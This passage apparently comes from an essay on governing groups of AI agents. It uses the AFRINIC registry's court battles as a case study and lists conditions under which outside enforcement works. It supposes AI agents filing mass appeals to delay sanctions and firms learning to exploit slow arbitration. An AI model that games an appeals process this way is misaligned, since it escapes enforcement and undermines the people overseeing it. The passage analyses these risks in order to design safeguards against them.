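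The vote did not take place until June 2025. ISPA's *AFRINIC Crisis Update for Stakeholders* (2025) reports that one party claimed authority to vote for nearly half of the members. One member who arrived to vote in person found that somebody else was already voting on its behalf. The receiver annulled the election. In July, Cloud Innovation asked the court to dissolve AFRINIC, and the prime minister of Mauritius gave the registry a legal status that protected it during an official investigation. Members elected a board in September.

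By November 2026, AFRINIC had only partly regained the ability to govern itself. It had held further elections, begun revising its constitution and chosen a chief executive to start in January 2027. But the board made that appointment with the receiver's consent, according to AFRINIC's *Latest News & Announcements (2026)*. The receiver was still in place, although he had applied to leave in 2025. The petition to dissolve the registry was also unresolved, and CircleID's sources, including an unnamed judge, expected it to return to court in February 2027.

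AFRINIC and Cloud Innovation could not agree on who counted as a member. Cloud Innovation appeared on the official company register in October 2026, in a category that carries rights to vote and appoint directors. According to Nkosi (2026), in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*, each side relies on a different court ruling from June 2025.

AFRINIC says the lawsuits have cost it millions of dollars and are an attempt to paralyse it. The company's head, Lu, disagrees, reporting in *Update on ruling by Supreme Court of Mauritius* (2022) that a judge found the company's case was not vexatious and could go to trial. A member facing expulsion should be able to appeal, so the lawsuits alone don't prove abuse. But a dispute over one member's addresses should not have left the whole registry unable to appoint its leaders. AFRINIC's staff kept its services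 running throughout, which suggests that a group should separate everyday operations from disputes over who is in charge.

AI agents could overload an appeals system much faster than people could. Suppose an arbitrator can decide ten appeals a day, and the group suspends each sanction until its appeal is decided. If one operator's agents file 100 appeals overnight, they can delay enforcement for ten days. The group could require a deposit for each appeal, limit how many each operator can file, or keep reversible sanctions in force while the arbitrator decides. Each of these measures would also make honest appeals harder.

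### When does outside help work?

The cases suggest that five conditions make a backstop more likely to help. The AI experiments described so far test only some of them.

| Condition | Evidence from people or incidents | Tested in those AI experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| Members help to write the rules that the outsider enforces | West Basin's users did, Colombia's villagers did not | No |
| Breaking the rules doesn't pay | The Colombian fine was about a seventh of the gain | Partly, in the simulated market |
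| Nobody gains by hurrying before a stop | China's circuit breaker and the theory of halts | No |
| The remedy comes early and removes the cause | OpenAI's agents rebuilt their board in two days | No, only seen in an incident |
| One member can't use it to stop everything else | AFRINIC's years in court | No |

These conditions can conflict. A stop that any operator can trigger will work quickly, but a rival could use it to halt everyone else's jobs. Requiring several operators to agree would prevent this but take longer, and agents can empty a budget in minutes. The right balance depends partly on whether the action can be reversed. A brief pause is easy to undo, so a single operator could be allowed to order one, while an expulsion or a permanent shutdown should need wider agreement.

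Researchers could test the last condition in the simulated market by letting firms appeal against fines and suspending each fine until a slow arbitrator decides. The safeguard would be working if firms appealed mostly when they were innocent, but if they also appealed whenever delay was profitable, they would have learned to exploit it.
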